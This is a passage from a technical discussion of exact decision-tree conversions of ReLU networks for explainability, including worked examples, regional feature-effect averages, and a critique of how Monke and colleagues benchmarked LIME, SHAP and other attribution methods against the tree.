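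The tree needs less computation than the network if the hidden layers have more neurons than the input has features, because every test in the tree works on the raw input. Aytekin considers this the usual case. The Forest Cover Type network has 54 features and a first layer of 64 neurons, and it takes about 11,500 multiplications and additions, compared with about 11,100 for a full path through the tree. If the same hidden layers sorted 784-pixel images into ten classes, the tree would need about 166,000 operations and the network about 105,000.

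Removing tests with only one possible result shortens the tree's paths, so a small tree can be faster than the network. But graphics cards are designed to apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits the network's matrix multiplications better than a tree's branches. An analyst who needs the tree only for explanations can therefore keep using the network for predictions.

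## Drawing an explanation from the tree

An exact tree can be as hard to read as the network it came from. In the tree that Monke and colleagues built for Forest Cover Type, the full rule for a single forest plot contains 5,280 numbers (96 tests of 55 numbers each), almost as many as the whole network. An analyst has to extract a shorter explanation, and every way of doing so omits some information. The network in the worked example is small enough to compare the options on one input, (0.9, 0.4), for which it outputs 0.9.

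### The path as a rule

The most complete explanation of a single output lists the conditions on its path and the function in its leaf:

> If x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₂ < 0.75, then y = 2.5 − 4x₂.

This rule is exact for every input that meets its conditions. It gives no information about other inputs, and it quickly gets longer as the network grows.

An explanation can omit a condition that the others already imply, such as x₁ + x₂ > 1 on path 110. Chu and colleagues remove such conditions in OpenBox, their method for explaining piecewise linear networks. For a network that distinguishes ankle boots from bags, they list only two conditions for a region that contains 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, but each condition combines 784 pixels.

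A rule can be shorter still if it only has to guarantee the predicted class. Suppose the network in the worked example predicts class A when y is positive. In leaf 111, this adds the condition x₂ < 0.625, which is enough by itself to guarantee class A, whatever the value of x₁. The other three conditions only determine which linear function applies, so the rule can omit them.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, studied this kind of redundancy in trees that test one feature at a time. In one of their examples, a path requires x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 1, but the last two conditions alone guarantee the prediction. They found redundant conditions in published trees, in trees from several learning algorithms and even in trees optimised to be small. They also proved that a path can contain arbitrarily more conditions than the prediction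 needs, so even a univariate tree does not automatically give concise explanations.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a simple check for unnecessary conditions on a path in a univariate tree. A condition is unnecessary if the rest of the path still conflicts with every path that leads to a different prediction. Two paths in such a tree conflict when they require incompatible values of the same feature, so the check is fast.

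Multivariate conditions can conflict jointly even when no two of them do, so checking for conflicts in an exact tree requires linear programs. After dropping a condition, the analyst checks each leaf for an input that meets the remaining conditions and gets a different class. If no leaf has one, the analyst leaves the condition out and tries the next. For a path of 96 conditions and a tree of 70,000 leaves, this could take 6.7 million linear programs, or almost two hours at one millisecond each. The tree must also contain every feasible region in the domain, or the check could approve a rule that is too broad.

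The shorter rule covers more inputs, but no single linear function applies to all of them. An analyst who gives x₂ < 0.625 as the reason for class A should not report the effect of −4 with it, because that effect applies only in leaf 111.

### The leaf's linear function

Most people will find the leaf function easier to read than the path. Monke and colleagues derive two quantities from the leaf function. The feature effect is a feature's effective weight, or the change in output per unit change in the feature while the input stays in the region. The feature contribution is that effect multiplied by the feature's value.

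At (0.9, 0.4), x₁ has an effect and a contribution of 0, and x₂ has an effect of −4 and a contribution of −1.6. Adding the contributions to the constant, 2.5, gives the output, 0.9. These numbers are exact, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that x₁ is irrelevant. If x₁ falls to 0.3, the output falls to 0.5.

As x₁ decreases, the output stays at 0.9 until x₁ reaches 0.6, where the input enters leaf 101. The output then falls to 0.5 as x₁ falls to 0.4, and stays there in leaf 001. The effect and contribution of x₁ are zero at both (0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4), even though the two inputs differ only in x₁ and their outputs differ by 0.4. x₁ influences the output through the path conditions, which determine the leaf and therefore the constant and the weight of x₂, and a bar chart of contributions would not show this influence.

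For the same reason, a contribution does not measure what happens when a feature is set to zero. Setting x₂ to zero gives the input (0.9, 0), which lies in leaf 101. The output there is 2.3, whereas subtracting x₂'s contribution of −1.6 from the original output gives 2.5.

Contributions also depend on where a feature's scale starts. If we measure x₂ from 0.5 and call the result z, the same leaf function becomes 0.5 − 4z. The input x₂ = 0.4 becomes z = −0.1, and its contribution changes from −1.6 to +0.4. A reader would now conclude that the feature pushes the output up, although the network's behaviour has not changed. Effects depend on a feature's unit but not on where its scale starts. Monke and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which makes effects easier to compare. But an increase of one unit then covers the feature's entire range and will often take the input out of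 the region.

In a classifier, each feature has a separate effect on each class's score. If a feature raises the scores of both class A and class B by 3 per unit, it has no influence on the choice between them. To explain why the network chose A over B, the analyst should therefore subtract each feature's effect on B's score from its effect on A's.

### What the gradient already provides

Aytekin's procedure for single predictions already gives one input's effective weights without a tree. So does the network's gradient, the list of rates at which its output changes with each feature. Away from the boundaries, a small enough change to the input leaves the activation pattern alone, so the output follows one linear function:

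> y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the linear function in each region. Differentiating that function with respect to xⱼ gives wⱼ, so the gradient equals the effective weights.

Standard neural-network software calculates gradients by working backwards through the layers. At (0.9, 0.4), it returns 0 for x₁ and −4 for x₂. The constant is the output minus the contributions, 0.9 − (−1.6) = 2.5. As a check, raising x₂ to 0.41 lowers the output by 0.04, which is 4 times the change in x₂.

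For a classifier, the gradient must be of the score, not the probability, because the effective weights describe the score. On a boundary, the gradient may not exist, and the value the software returns depends on its convention for the derivative of ReLU at zero.

Anyone who only wants local effects and contributions can therefore skip the conversion. The gradient alone doesn't show how far the linear function applies. To find out, the analyst can also differentiate each hidden neuron's sum, which gives all the conditions on that input's path. The full tree also gives the conditions and functions of all the other regions.

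Checking every region can show how an input affects the output across the whole network, which no single gradient can do. In the six feasible leaves of the worked network, the effect of x₂ is 0, −2 or −4. Because the output is continuous, this proves that raising x₂ never raises the output. The effect of x₁ is −2 in one leaf and 2 in another, so raising x₁ can lower or raise the output. A lender could use the same method to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

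### The nearest different outcome and the region's edge

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would lead to a different outcome. To find the smallest change, the analyst searches each leaf for the closest input with another predicted class and keeps the closest overall. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, each search is a linear program.

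The nearest input to (0.9, 0.4) outside class A is (0.9, 0.625), at a distance of 0.225, because every input with x₂ < 0.625 is in class A. For the same reason, changing x₁ alone can never change its class. The earlier finding that x₁ matters still holds, since lowering x₁ to 0.3 changes the score from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the class stays the same.

The analyst can add constraints to the search, such as keeping a person's age fixed. If the tree lacks some regions, a missing region may contain a closer input, so the distance found is only an upper limit on the smallest distance.

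Izza and colleagues study a related explanation that lists which features to change to reverse a prediction, but not by how much. They prove that these sets of features are closely linked to the sets that guarantee a prediction. In one of their examples, x₂ and x₄ together guarantee the prediction, and so do x₃ and x₅, so reversing that prediction requires changing at least one feature from each pair.

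It is also useful to calculate the distance from the input to the edge of its region, within which the leaf function applies. For each neuron on the path, the analyst divides the absolute value of its sum by the length of its effective weight vector, excluding the constant, and takes the smallest result. At (0.9, 0.4), the sum for h₂ is 0.3 and its weight vector (1, 1) has length √2, which gives a distance of about 0.212. The other two boundaries are farther away, so this is the distance to the edge.

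Crossing the edge can change the explanation abruptly even when the prediction barely changes. At x₂ = 0.4, moving x₁ from 0.61 to 0.59 changes the effect of x₁ from 0 to 2, while the output only moves from 0.90 to 0.88. Showing the explanations from both sides is therefore useful even when the input is much farther from the edge than rounding error.

Monke and colleagues list counterfactuals and the distance to the next activation pattern as possible uses of their trees but leave them to future work.

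### Averages over regions

A summary of the whole network has to combine many leaf functions, which Monke and colleagues do at three levels. Let wₘⱼ be the effective weight of feature j in region m, nₘ the number of dataset inputs in that region, and R the number of regions with at least one such input.

- **Local:** the effect is wₘⱼ, and the contribution is wₘⱼxⱼ.
- **Regional:** the effect is still wₘⱼ. The contribution is (1/nₘ) Σ |wₘⱼxⱼ|, summed over the inputs in region m.
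- **Global:** the effect is (1/R) Σ wₘⱼ, summed over the regions. The contribution is the sum of the regional contributions divided by R.

For classifiers, they calculate these values separately for each class. Regional and global contributions use absolute values, so positive and negative contributions do not cancel. A separate measure, the feature direction, gives the sign of the average signed contribution.

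Nothing similar prevents global effects from cancelling, and both global averages weight every region equally. Suppose a dataset for the worked network has 100 inputs. Ninety-nine are in region 101, with averages of 0.7 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, and one is in region 011, at (0.5, 0.7).

| | Region 101 (99 inputs) | Region 011 (1 input) | Global value | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
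| Effect of x₁ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.96 |
| Contribution of x₁ | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.40 |
| Effect of x₂ | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Contribution of x₂ | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.21 |

The global effect of x₁ is zero, although raising x₁ raises the output for 99 of the 100 inputs. The single input in region 011 also nearly quadruples the global contribution of x₂. Weighting each region by its number of inputs prevents a single input from having this much influence, but effects can still cancel. With 50 inputs in each region, the average effect of x₁ would be zero with or without weighting. Reporting the average absolute effect, or the range of effects, would reveal the cancellation.

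Real regions can be just as uneven. In the network for ankle boots and bags, the training images fall into three regions containing 7,988, 9 and 3 images. If the regions were weighted equally, the 12 images in the two smallest would account for two thirds of the global average.

Weighting regions equally also makes the result depend on how the network divides the input space, even if its outputs stay the same. Suppose someone adds a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero that is on for some of the 99 inputs and off for the others. The network still computes the same function, but region 101 now counts as two regions, so the global effect of x₁ rises from 0 to (2 + 2 − 2)/3, or about 0.67. These global values are therefore exact for one network's regions, but they can differ between networks that compute the same function.

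Sudjianto and colleagues use a different measure. For each feature, they square the effective weight in every region, multiply the square by the number of training inputs there and add up the results. They divide this sum by the total for all features and the constant. In the two-region example, x₁ and x₂ each get 48%, and the constant gets 4%. Squaring stops opposite effects from cancelling, but it removes their direction and exaggerates steep slopes. One input in a region where the weight is 100 counts as much as 10,000 inputs in a region where the weight is 1.

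### Explaining a network region by region

OpenBox avoids averaging by keeping a separate linear classifier for each region. Like RENTT, it covers only the regions that contain data and can add others later. It uses the weights of the classifier in the input's region to explain the prediction, and the weights in the region's boundary conditions to explain why the input belongs to that region.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on three datasets. The first had 20,000 artificial points with two features, and its network, with 22 hidden neurons, produced 266 regions out of about 4.2 million possible patterns. The other two came from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes and accessories. A network with ten hidden neurons that distinguished ankle boots from bags had 78 regions out of 1,024 possible patterns, and one of the same size that distinguished coats from pullovers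 had 23.

The researchers took 600 test images from each pair and compared the weights used to explain each image with those for its nearest neighbour. The weights pointed in exactly the same direction for about half the images, as expected when neighbours share a region, but many similar images received different explanations. OpenBox still gave more consistent results than LIME, a method that fits a simple model around each input.

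The researchers also set the most heavily weighted pixels to zero and recorded how much the prediction changed. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed it more on average than zeroing those chosen by LIME. This suggests that the weights identify influential pixels, although large edits can move an image into another region, where the original weights no longer apply.

An exact explanation was not always easy to understand. Pictures of the weights highlighted recognisable parts of boots and bags, such as the heel and ankle, but were cluttered for coats and pullovers. The researchers then trained new networks whose weights could not be negative and were mostly close to zero. The collar of the coat and the shoulders of the pullover stood out in the new pictures, but these explain only the new networks, not the original ones. Test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% before the change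 and 83.9% for logistic regression, which uses a single linear function for all images.

With the constraints, a single region contained more than 98% of the coat and pullover training images. In such cases, one leaf function describes nearly all the data, and the analyst can study the exceptions separately. The weights also helped explain mistakes. The network classified one coat as a pullover because its scattered mosaic pattern matched more of the pullover weights than the coat weights.

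Regions were much less helpful for a credit dataset that Sudjianto and colleagues studied. Their network had four layers of 40 neurons and divided roughly 7,900 training cases into 7,423 regions. About 98% of the regions contained only one case or only cases with the same outcome. The list of leaf functions is almost as long as the list of applicants, so it is not a useful summary. The researchers also question whether the functions in such small regions are reliable. The functions describe the network exactly, but one applicant provides very little evidence that the same relationship holds for similar people.

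Their remedy is to merge neighbouring regions with similar functions and fit a new linear model to the data in each group. For the credit dataset, this left a single group, so ordinary logistic regression was enough. Over 100 repetitions on this dataset, the merged models had an average AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the networks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it doesn't measure how often the merged model agrees with the network. Merging and refitting turns an exact description into a surrogate, and the researchers' p-values for the new coefficients apply to the refitted models, not the original network.

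They also applied the method to home loans, using a dataset they had modified for confidentiality. A network with two layers of five neurons had 62 regions, which they merged into three. The largest held 85% of the loans. Of the other two, one held mostly defaults and the other mostly non-defaults. In the region with mostly defaults, whether the borrower was already behind on payments mattered most. The merged model's test AUC was 0.839, slightly above the network's 0.832.

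A lender might therefore prefer to make its decisions with the three linear models, whose coefficients would then explain the scores exactly. But the original network would still assign each loan to one of the three groups, and to explain that assignment the lender would need the conditions of the original 62 regions. Sudjianto and colleagues also built a replacement network with three hidden neurons, which works without the original and had an AUC of 0.837.

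### Whether people understand the result

A short explanation can still be hard to understand. The condition x₁ + x₂ > 1 is easy to interpret if both features are exam marks, but hard if one is age and the other is blood pressure. With dozens of features, a condition may have no everyday meaning. Showing only the five largest weights makes it readable, but the omitted weights can still determine which side of the boundary an input falls on, so the shortened condition is no longer guaranteed to be faithful to the network.

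The evidence for readability in this work comes mostly from expert judgement. Chu and colleagues themselves inspected the pictures of the weights. Sudjianto and colleagues checked whether the effects matched business intuition, such as whether a higher credit score lowers the risk of default. Izza and colleagues equate interpretability with brevity, citing the limits of human cognition. None of these checks measures whether a reader of the explanation can predict the network's behaviour.

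Monke and colleagues cite Suh and colleagues (2025), who observe that many papers on explainable AI lack user studies. Monke and colleagues propose a user study of their own feature-importance method to test whether its theoretical soundness has practical benefits, such as helping people spot incorrect decisions.

A useful study would ask about changes that cross a boundary. One group of participants could see the effects at (0.9, 0.4) and predict what happens when x₁ falls to 0.3. Many would probably answer that nothing happens, because the effect of x₁ is zero. A second group could see the path conditions and the neighbouring leaf functions as well. If the second group did no better, the extra information would be exact but of little practical use to the participants.

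## Testing other explanation methods against the tree

An exact tree lets an analyst test other explanation methods in two ways. The analyst can run a method on both the network and the tree, where the answers should match because the two models compute the same function. The analyst can also run the method on the network and compare its answer with the effective weights in the tree's leaves.

Monke and colleagues applied both tests to five common methods. The first three below are local methods, which explain one prediction at a time. The last two are global methods, which give each feature one value for the whole model.

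- LIME runs the model on random variations of an input and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. It starts from background data, switches the features one at a time to their values in the input, and averages each feature's effect on the output over different orders of switching.
- BreakDown also switches the features one at a time, but in a single order.
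- Shapley Effects divide the variation in a model's output among the features.
- SAGE divides the model's predictive power among the features, so it also needs the correct answers.

None of these methods looks inside the model. They run it on chosen inputs and work from the outputs.

The researchers used two simple synthetic functions, y = |x| and y = 4x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, because their correct explanations seem obvious. They also used seven public datasets, two for regression (diabetes progression in 442 patients and California house prices) and five for classification (Iris, a diabetes diagnosis, wine quality, Car Evaluation and Forest Cover Type). They left every method at its default settings and gave it at most 1,000 background examples. The three local methods needed too much memory to run on Forest Cover Type.

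### Running a method on both models

Monke and colleagues report differences as relative errors. A relative error is the root-mean-square difference between two sets of values, divided by the average size of the values. For the local methods, the relative errors between network and tree were:

| Task | LIME | SHAP | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = \|x\| | 2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Linear function | 20% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
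| Diabetes progression | 12% | 22% | under 0.001% |
| California Housing | 38% | 52% | 4% |
| Diabetes diagnosis (2 classes) | 14% | 26% | under 0.001% |
| Iris (3 classes) | 248% | 270% | 226% |
| Wine quality (3 classes) | 150% | 249% | 225% |
| Car Evaluation (4 classes) | 277% | 274% | 278% |

The global methods differed by 3% to 18% on most tasks. On Forest Cover Type, the difference was 321% for Shapley Effects and 141% for SAGE.

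Monke and colleagues conclude that the methods depend on how a model is implemented, which is hard to reconcile with how the methods work. If two models return the same output for every input a method tries, and the method makes the same random choices both times, its explanations must match. A large difference between the explanations must therefore come from different random choices or different model outputs.

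Random choices probably explain much of the difference for LIME and SHAP on the regression tasks. An analyst can measure this noise by running each method twice on the network alone.

BreakDown makes no random choices when it uses the same background data and the same order. Its results for the network and the tree matched almost perfectly on the diabetes diagnosis and failed to match only on the three tasks with more than two classes. This pattern would appear if the two runs explained different classes, such as the probability of one iris species for the network and another for the tree. Monke and colleagues do not say which output each run explained. They suggest that the methods may be sensitive to the boundaries between classes, but the diabetes diagnosis has such a boundary too. They also suggest that small average values inflate the relative errors, but this could only enlarge an existing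 difference.

On Forest Cover Type, SAGE gave one soil type a value of 0.058 for the network and −0.83 for the tree. Pruning the tree may have caused this difference. SAGE usually removes a feature by filling in values from other examples, so it can create a plot of forest with two soil types or none. The pruned tree may have no path for such a plot. For a fair test, the tree must match the network on these artificial inputs as well as on the dataset.

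Methods that pass information backwards through a network's layers could give different answers for two networks that compute the same function, but they cannot run on a tree, which has no layers. If a method that uses only outputs gives very different answers for the network and the tree, an analyst should look for a fault in the set-up before attributing the difference to the method.

### Comparing a method with the leaf weights

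In the second test, Monke and colleagues treated the tree's feature contributions (effective weight times feature value) as the ground truth. The local methods differed from these contributions by 153% to 549% on the regression tasks and by 1,696% to 10,379% on the classification tasks. On classification, the three methods differed from one another by only 44% to 496%.

The researchers also compared each global method's ranking of the features with the tree's. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no systematic agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. Both methods scored 1.0 on the linear function and at least 0.95 on the diabetes diagnosis, but about 0 on Car Evaluation and about −0.4 on Forest Cover Type.

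Monke and colleagues conclude that the other methods fail to capture the true importance of the features, but concede that a comparison like theirs may favour whichever meaning of "importance" its designers prefer. We can see how much this matters in the small worked network, where we can calculate every value by hand.

Take the input (0.9, 0.4) again, and use (0.3, 0.8) as the baseline that stands in for background data. Shapley values require the network's output for each combination of baseline and actual values:

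| | x₂ = 0.8 (baseline) | x₂ = 0.4 (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.3 (baseline) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 0.9 (actual) | −0.5 | 0.9 |

If x₁ switches first, the output falls from 0.3 to −0.5, a change of −0.8. If x₁ switches second, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of +0.4. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these changes, −0.2. For x₂, the changes are +0.2 and +1.4, so its Shapley value is +0.8. BreakDown reports the changes for one order without averaging.

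| Explanation | Starting value | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf contributions | 2.5 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.9 |
| BreakDown, x₁ first | 0.3 | −0.8 | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| BreakDown, x₂ first | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.9 |

All four explanations are correct, and each adds up to the network's output. They disagree even about the sign of x₂'s contribution because they measure different things. The Shapley value is positive because lowering x₂ from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the output, while the leaf contribution is negative because the term −4x₂ is negative in the formula that applies at this input.

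The baseline matters just as much. With (0.3, 0.4) as the baseline, setting x₂ to 0.4 doesn't change the output, so the Shapley values are +0.4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

These Shapley values are exact, but they look badly wrong if we score them as Monke and colleagues score SHAP. With (0.3, 0.8) as the baseline, they differ from the leaf contributions by 0.2 for x₁, 2.4 for x₂ and 2.2 for the starting value. The root-mean-square difference is 1.88, and the two Shapley values average 0.5 in absolute value, so the relative error is 377%.

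### Where the large errors come from

The synthetic functions let us check how much of the reported error comes from the baseline. For y = |x|, SHAP starts from the average output, 0.5, so it gives the feature a value of |x| − 0.5. The tree starts from 0 and gives it |x|, so the two values always differ by 0.5. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, SHAP's values average 0.25 in size, so the relative error should be 200%, close to the 199% that Monke and colleagues report.

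The linear function gives a similar result. The features average about 0.1, so SHAP gives x₁ a value of 4(x₁ − 0.1), whereas the tree gives it 4x₁. The differences are 0.4 for x₁, 0.1 for x₂, almost nothing for x₃ and 0.5 for the starting value. Their root mean square is 0.32. If the features are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, SHAP's values average 0.083 in size. An exact SHAP calculation would then have a relative error of about 389%, close to the reported 383%.

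Monke and colleagues recognise that SHAP and BreakDown agree with the tree on both functions except for the starting value. They count this difference as error because they consider the starting value part of each explanation. This is a defensible way to measure how much two explanations differ, but it cannot show which one is wrong.

LIME has a problem of its own on y = |x|. Even after the researchers adjusted for the starting value, its values formed plateaus, so inputs with different outputs received the same explanation. Other settings turned the plateaus into a smooth S-shaped curve. It is fair to criticise LIME for this, because the network is almost exactly linear on each side of zero.

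On the classification tasks, some of the error comes from the way the researchers calculated it. They say they divide by the average size of both methods' values, but in the tables for local methods they divide by the average size of the first method's values alone. On Car Evaluation, SHAP's values average only about 0.057, so a difference of 5.93 becomes an error of 10,379%. The tree's global contributions average 3.4 in size. If its local contributions are about as large, dividing by the average of both methods would give roughly 340%.

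The units probably differ too. The leaves hold scores, whereas SHAP's small values look like changes in probability, and a large change in score can be a tiny change in probability. Monke and colleagues do not say which output the other methods explained, so anyone repeating the comparison should check that first.

Rank agreement on Car Evaluation is low for a simpler reason. Both global methods rank safety first. In the tree, safety has the third-largest contribution, but the comparison puts it last of the six features because it is negative. Ranking the contributions by size, ignoring sign, raises alpha from 0.005 to about 0.42, so the methods still disagree, but much less.

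Shapley Effects and SAGE give nearly correct values for the features of the linear function, although Monke and colleagues also say that both methods greatly underestimate them. They expected 4 for x₁ and got about 0.055. Shapley Effects measure variance, and for independent features in a linear function, each feature's share is its squared weight times its variance. With values spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the variance is 0.0033, so the correct answers are 16 × 0.0033 = 0.053 for x₁ and 0.0033 for x₂. SAGE should give almost the same values, because this network makes hardly any errors. Because the weights are squared, x₁ receives about 16 times as much as x₂ instead of four times as much. Only the feature effect equals 4 for x₁. Even the tree's own contribution is 0.39.

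### Speed

The tree's contributions took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds to calculate, compared with 13 to 28 seconds for LIME, 26 to 76 for BreakDown and 74 to 198 for SHAP. Monke and colleagues report speed-ups of 300 to 500 times over LIME and 1,800 to 7,500 times over SHAP, but the times in their tables imply about 300 to 980 and 3,000 to 7,900. The speed-up varies more for global explanations. The tree was about ten times as fast as SAGE on Iris, while on Car Evaluation it took 0.02 seconds and SAGE took 222.

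The researchers call the local times "sub-millisecond", but 0.02 seconds is 20 milliseconds. The description could be right for a single explanation if each run covered many inputs.

The researchers also do not say whether the total times in their tables include building the tree, a step they mark separately in a chart. They acknowledge that this step takes the most computation in their method, and they leave open how large a network must be before the other methods need less. An analyst who only needs contributions can skip the step by using the gradient. Comparing speed with SHAP is of limited use, since SHAP is used to answer a different question and runs the model many times to do so.

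### Judging a claim of ground truth

Recent work on evaluating explanations uses "ground truth" in at least two senses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. A network can ignore features that determine the label or rely on features unrelated to it. The tree describes only the model, which is what someone checking fidelity needs.

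Many benchmarks start from the data instead and assume that the model has learned what its designers intended. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined" for real-world datasets, because models may rely on unexpected shortcuts. It places circles, squares and triangles on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct explanation, since the background does not predict the class. Similarly, the software package *xaitimesynth* (2026) inserts a pattern at a known position in a time series. If the pattern is the only useful information, an accurate model probably relies on it.

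This assumption is reasonable for finding explanations that highlight the background, but weaker for details within the shape. A network might recognise a square from one corner, and a method that correctly highlighted only that corner would score lower for missing the rest.

*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the assumption by pairing each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model. Its reason is the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict equally well but work in different ways. With a handcrafted model, we know exactly how the output depends on each feature. An exact tree gives us similar knowledge about a trained network.

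Even someone who knows the model completely must still choose a baseline. In one of its benchmarks, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates labels from five of 20 features using known linear weights. It defines each feature's true importance as the size of its weight times its distance from the mean, as a share of the total. Monke and colleagues multiply the weight by the feature's value without subtracting the mean. At an average input to their linear function, the first definition gives x₁ a value of 0 before dividing by the total, while the second gives 0.4. SHAP would match the first definition but not the second, although the function is the same.

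A more convincing benchmark uses a case where the definitions agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for models that classify text. They plant particular words as shortcuts in the training data, check that the trained model uses them instead of assuming it does, and then test whether an explanation method ranks those words near the top. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether a word's importance is 0.4 or 0.8.

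Monke and colleagues suggest using the tree's contributions to choose the best metric for scoring explanations, then applying that metric to models too large to convert. But a metric chosen this way could favour methods that measure contributions from zero, as the tree does, over equally correct methods that measure them from an average.

A claim of ground truth should therefore specify the model, the output (a score or a probability, and for which class), the quantity measured and the baseline. The analyst can then check whether an exact calculation of what the method is meant to measure would pass the comparison. If it would not, the comparison does not test the method's correctness.

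By this rule, the tree's feature effects are a fair test for a version of LIME that fits a linear model to the network's scores, if all the variations it tries stay within one linear region. LIME's slopes should then equal the effective weights. The leaf contributions are not a fair test for SHAP, which should instead be compared with exact Shapley values calculated using the same output and background data. With the eight features of California Housing and 1,000 background examples, this calculation takes at most 256,000 runs of the network for each input and does not require a tree.

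## When only part of the model can be converted

Few large models meet the conditions for exact conversion, because attention and some normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. Large convolutional networks with ReLU often meet them, but have too many neurons for a tree that covers every input. An analyst can still convert one part of such a model, train a tree to imitate the whole, or prove a narrower claim without a tree. Each option gives a different guarantee, so the analyst has to restate it with the network f, domain D and tolerance e that apply.

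### Converting the last layers

An analyst can cut a network at any layer. The front part turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and the back part turns those features into the output. Any values that a skip connection carries across the cut also count as features. Only the back part has to be convertible to a tree, so the front part can contain attention, smooth activation functions or anything else. If the tree matches the back part for every list of features, then running the front part and passing its features to the tree gives the network's output for every input.

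Cutting the worked network after h₁ and h₂ leaves a tree with one test. If h₁ − h₂ > −0.5, then y = 2h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5; otherwise, y = −0.5. At (0.9, 0.4), the front part gives h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.3, and the tree returns 0.9 as before.

This tree has two leaves instead of six and is still exact, but it explains less because it shows only how the output depends on h₁ and h₂, not how they depend on the input. It gives h₁ an effect of 2 and h₂ an effect of −2. At this input, both rise with x₁ and their effects cancel, so x₁ has no effect on the output, but the tree doesn't show this.

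The tree also gives outputs for combinations of feature values that the front part never produces. On the unit square, h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1, but the tree accepts h₁ = h₂ = 1. A property proved for every combination of feature values also holds for the network, but a proof may fail because of a combination that no input can produce. For the same reason, no change to the input may be able to produce a counterfactual such as "raise h₂ and leave h₁ alone".

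The size of the tree depends only on the back part. If 512 features feed a last hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons, the full tree has 65,536 leaves, however deep the front part is. Each test uses a weighted sum of the 512 features, which are unnamed. An analyst can try to name each feature by studying which inputs activate it, but the conversion doesn't guarantee that the names are accurate.

### Neural-backed decision trees

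The simplest place to split a classifier is just before its final linear layer, and *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) starts from this split. The final layer holds one list of weights per class, and a class's score is the weighted sum of the features. *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), an article by the same team for a wider audience, points out that this layer is already equivalent to a tree with one root and one leaf per class. The equivalence is exact but explains nothing, because the tree makes its whole decision in one step. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, that step is a choice among 1,000 leaves.

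Neural-backed decision trees add levels between the root and the classes. A clustering algorithm builds this hierarchy by repeatedly joining the classes with the most similar weights. Each inner node gets the average weights of the classes below it. At every node, a softmax over the children's scores gives each child a probability. The tree multiplies the probabilities along each path and predicts the class with the highest product.

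The deeper tree is no longer equivalent to the final layer. Suppose the layer gives classes A, B and C the scores 3, 0 and 2, and the tree first separates {A, B} from C. The score for {A, B} is the average, 1.5, so C gets a probability of 62% at the root. A gets 95% of the remaining 38%, or 36%. The tree therefore predicts C, while the network predicts A, the class with the highest score.

Wan and colleagues therefore train the network further, or from scratch, with an extra loss term that rewards correct choices at the inner nodes. For a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the original accuracy was 75.92%. The tree reached only 61.93% without the extra term and 77.09% with it. Their larger networks gave similar results after this training:

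| Dataset | Network | Original network's accuracy | Neural-backed tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 77.23% | 76.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 67.65% | 67.72% |

These are good results for a tree, but they measure accuracy, not fidelity. Given their accuracies on ImageNet, the tree and the original network could disagree on anywhere from 0.6% to 46% of the images. The method trains a new tree-shaped classifier instead of converting an existing one, so the tree is no evidence about how the original network decides.

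This gap does not arise if an organisation deploys the tree itself, because the tree is the model in use. The reported path is still an incomplete explanation, because the tree chooses a class by comparing the products for all classes. The winning path can therefore include a branch to which its node gave a lower probability than the alternative.

The names of the nodes also need separate evidence. Wan and colleagues take them from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, by finding the most specific concept that all the classes below a node share. They then test a name such as "animal" on images of animals that weren't in the training data. They can name only some of the nodes on ImageNet.

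### Learning a tree on the last hidden layer

Extended C-Net, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, grows a C5 tree on the outputs of the last hidden layer and leaves the network unchanged. To rewrite a test such as "the output of neuron j is above c" as a test on a weighted sum of the raw features, it uses an exact tree for the earlier layers to find which of their neurons are on.

Replacing ReLU(s) with s in C5's tests doesn't change their results. ReLU outputs are never negative, so C5's thresholds aren't either, and ReLU(s) exceeds a non-negative threshold exactly when s does. Any disagreement with the network therefore comes from the C5 tree or from later pruning. The network's output unit combines all the neurons of the last hidden layer, so its boundary is slanted in the space of their outputs, and C5 has to approximate it with a staircase. But the exact part of the tree can stop a layer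 early. For two hidden layers of five neurons each, it needs at most 32 branches instead of 1,024, not counting those C5 adds.

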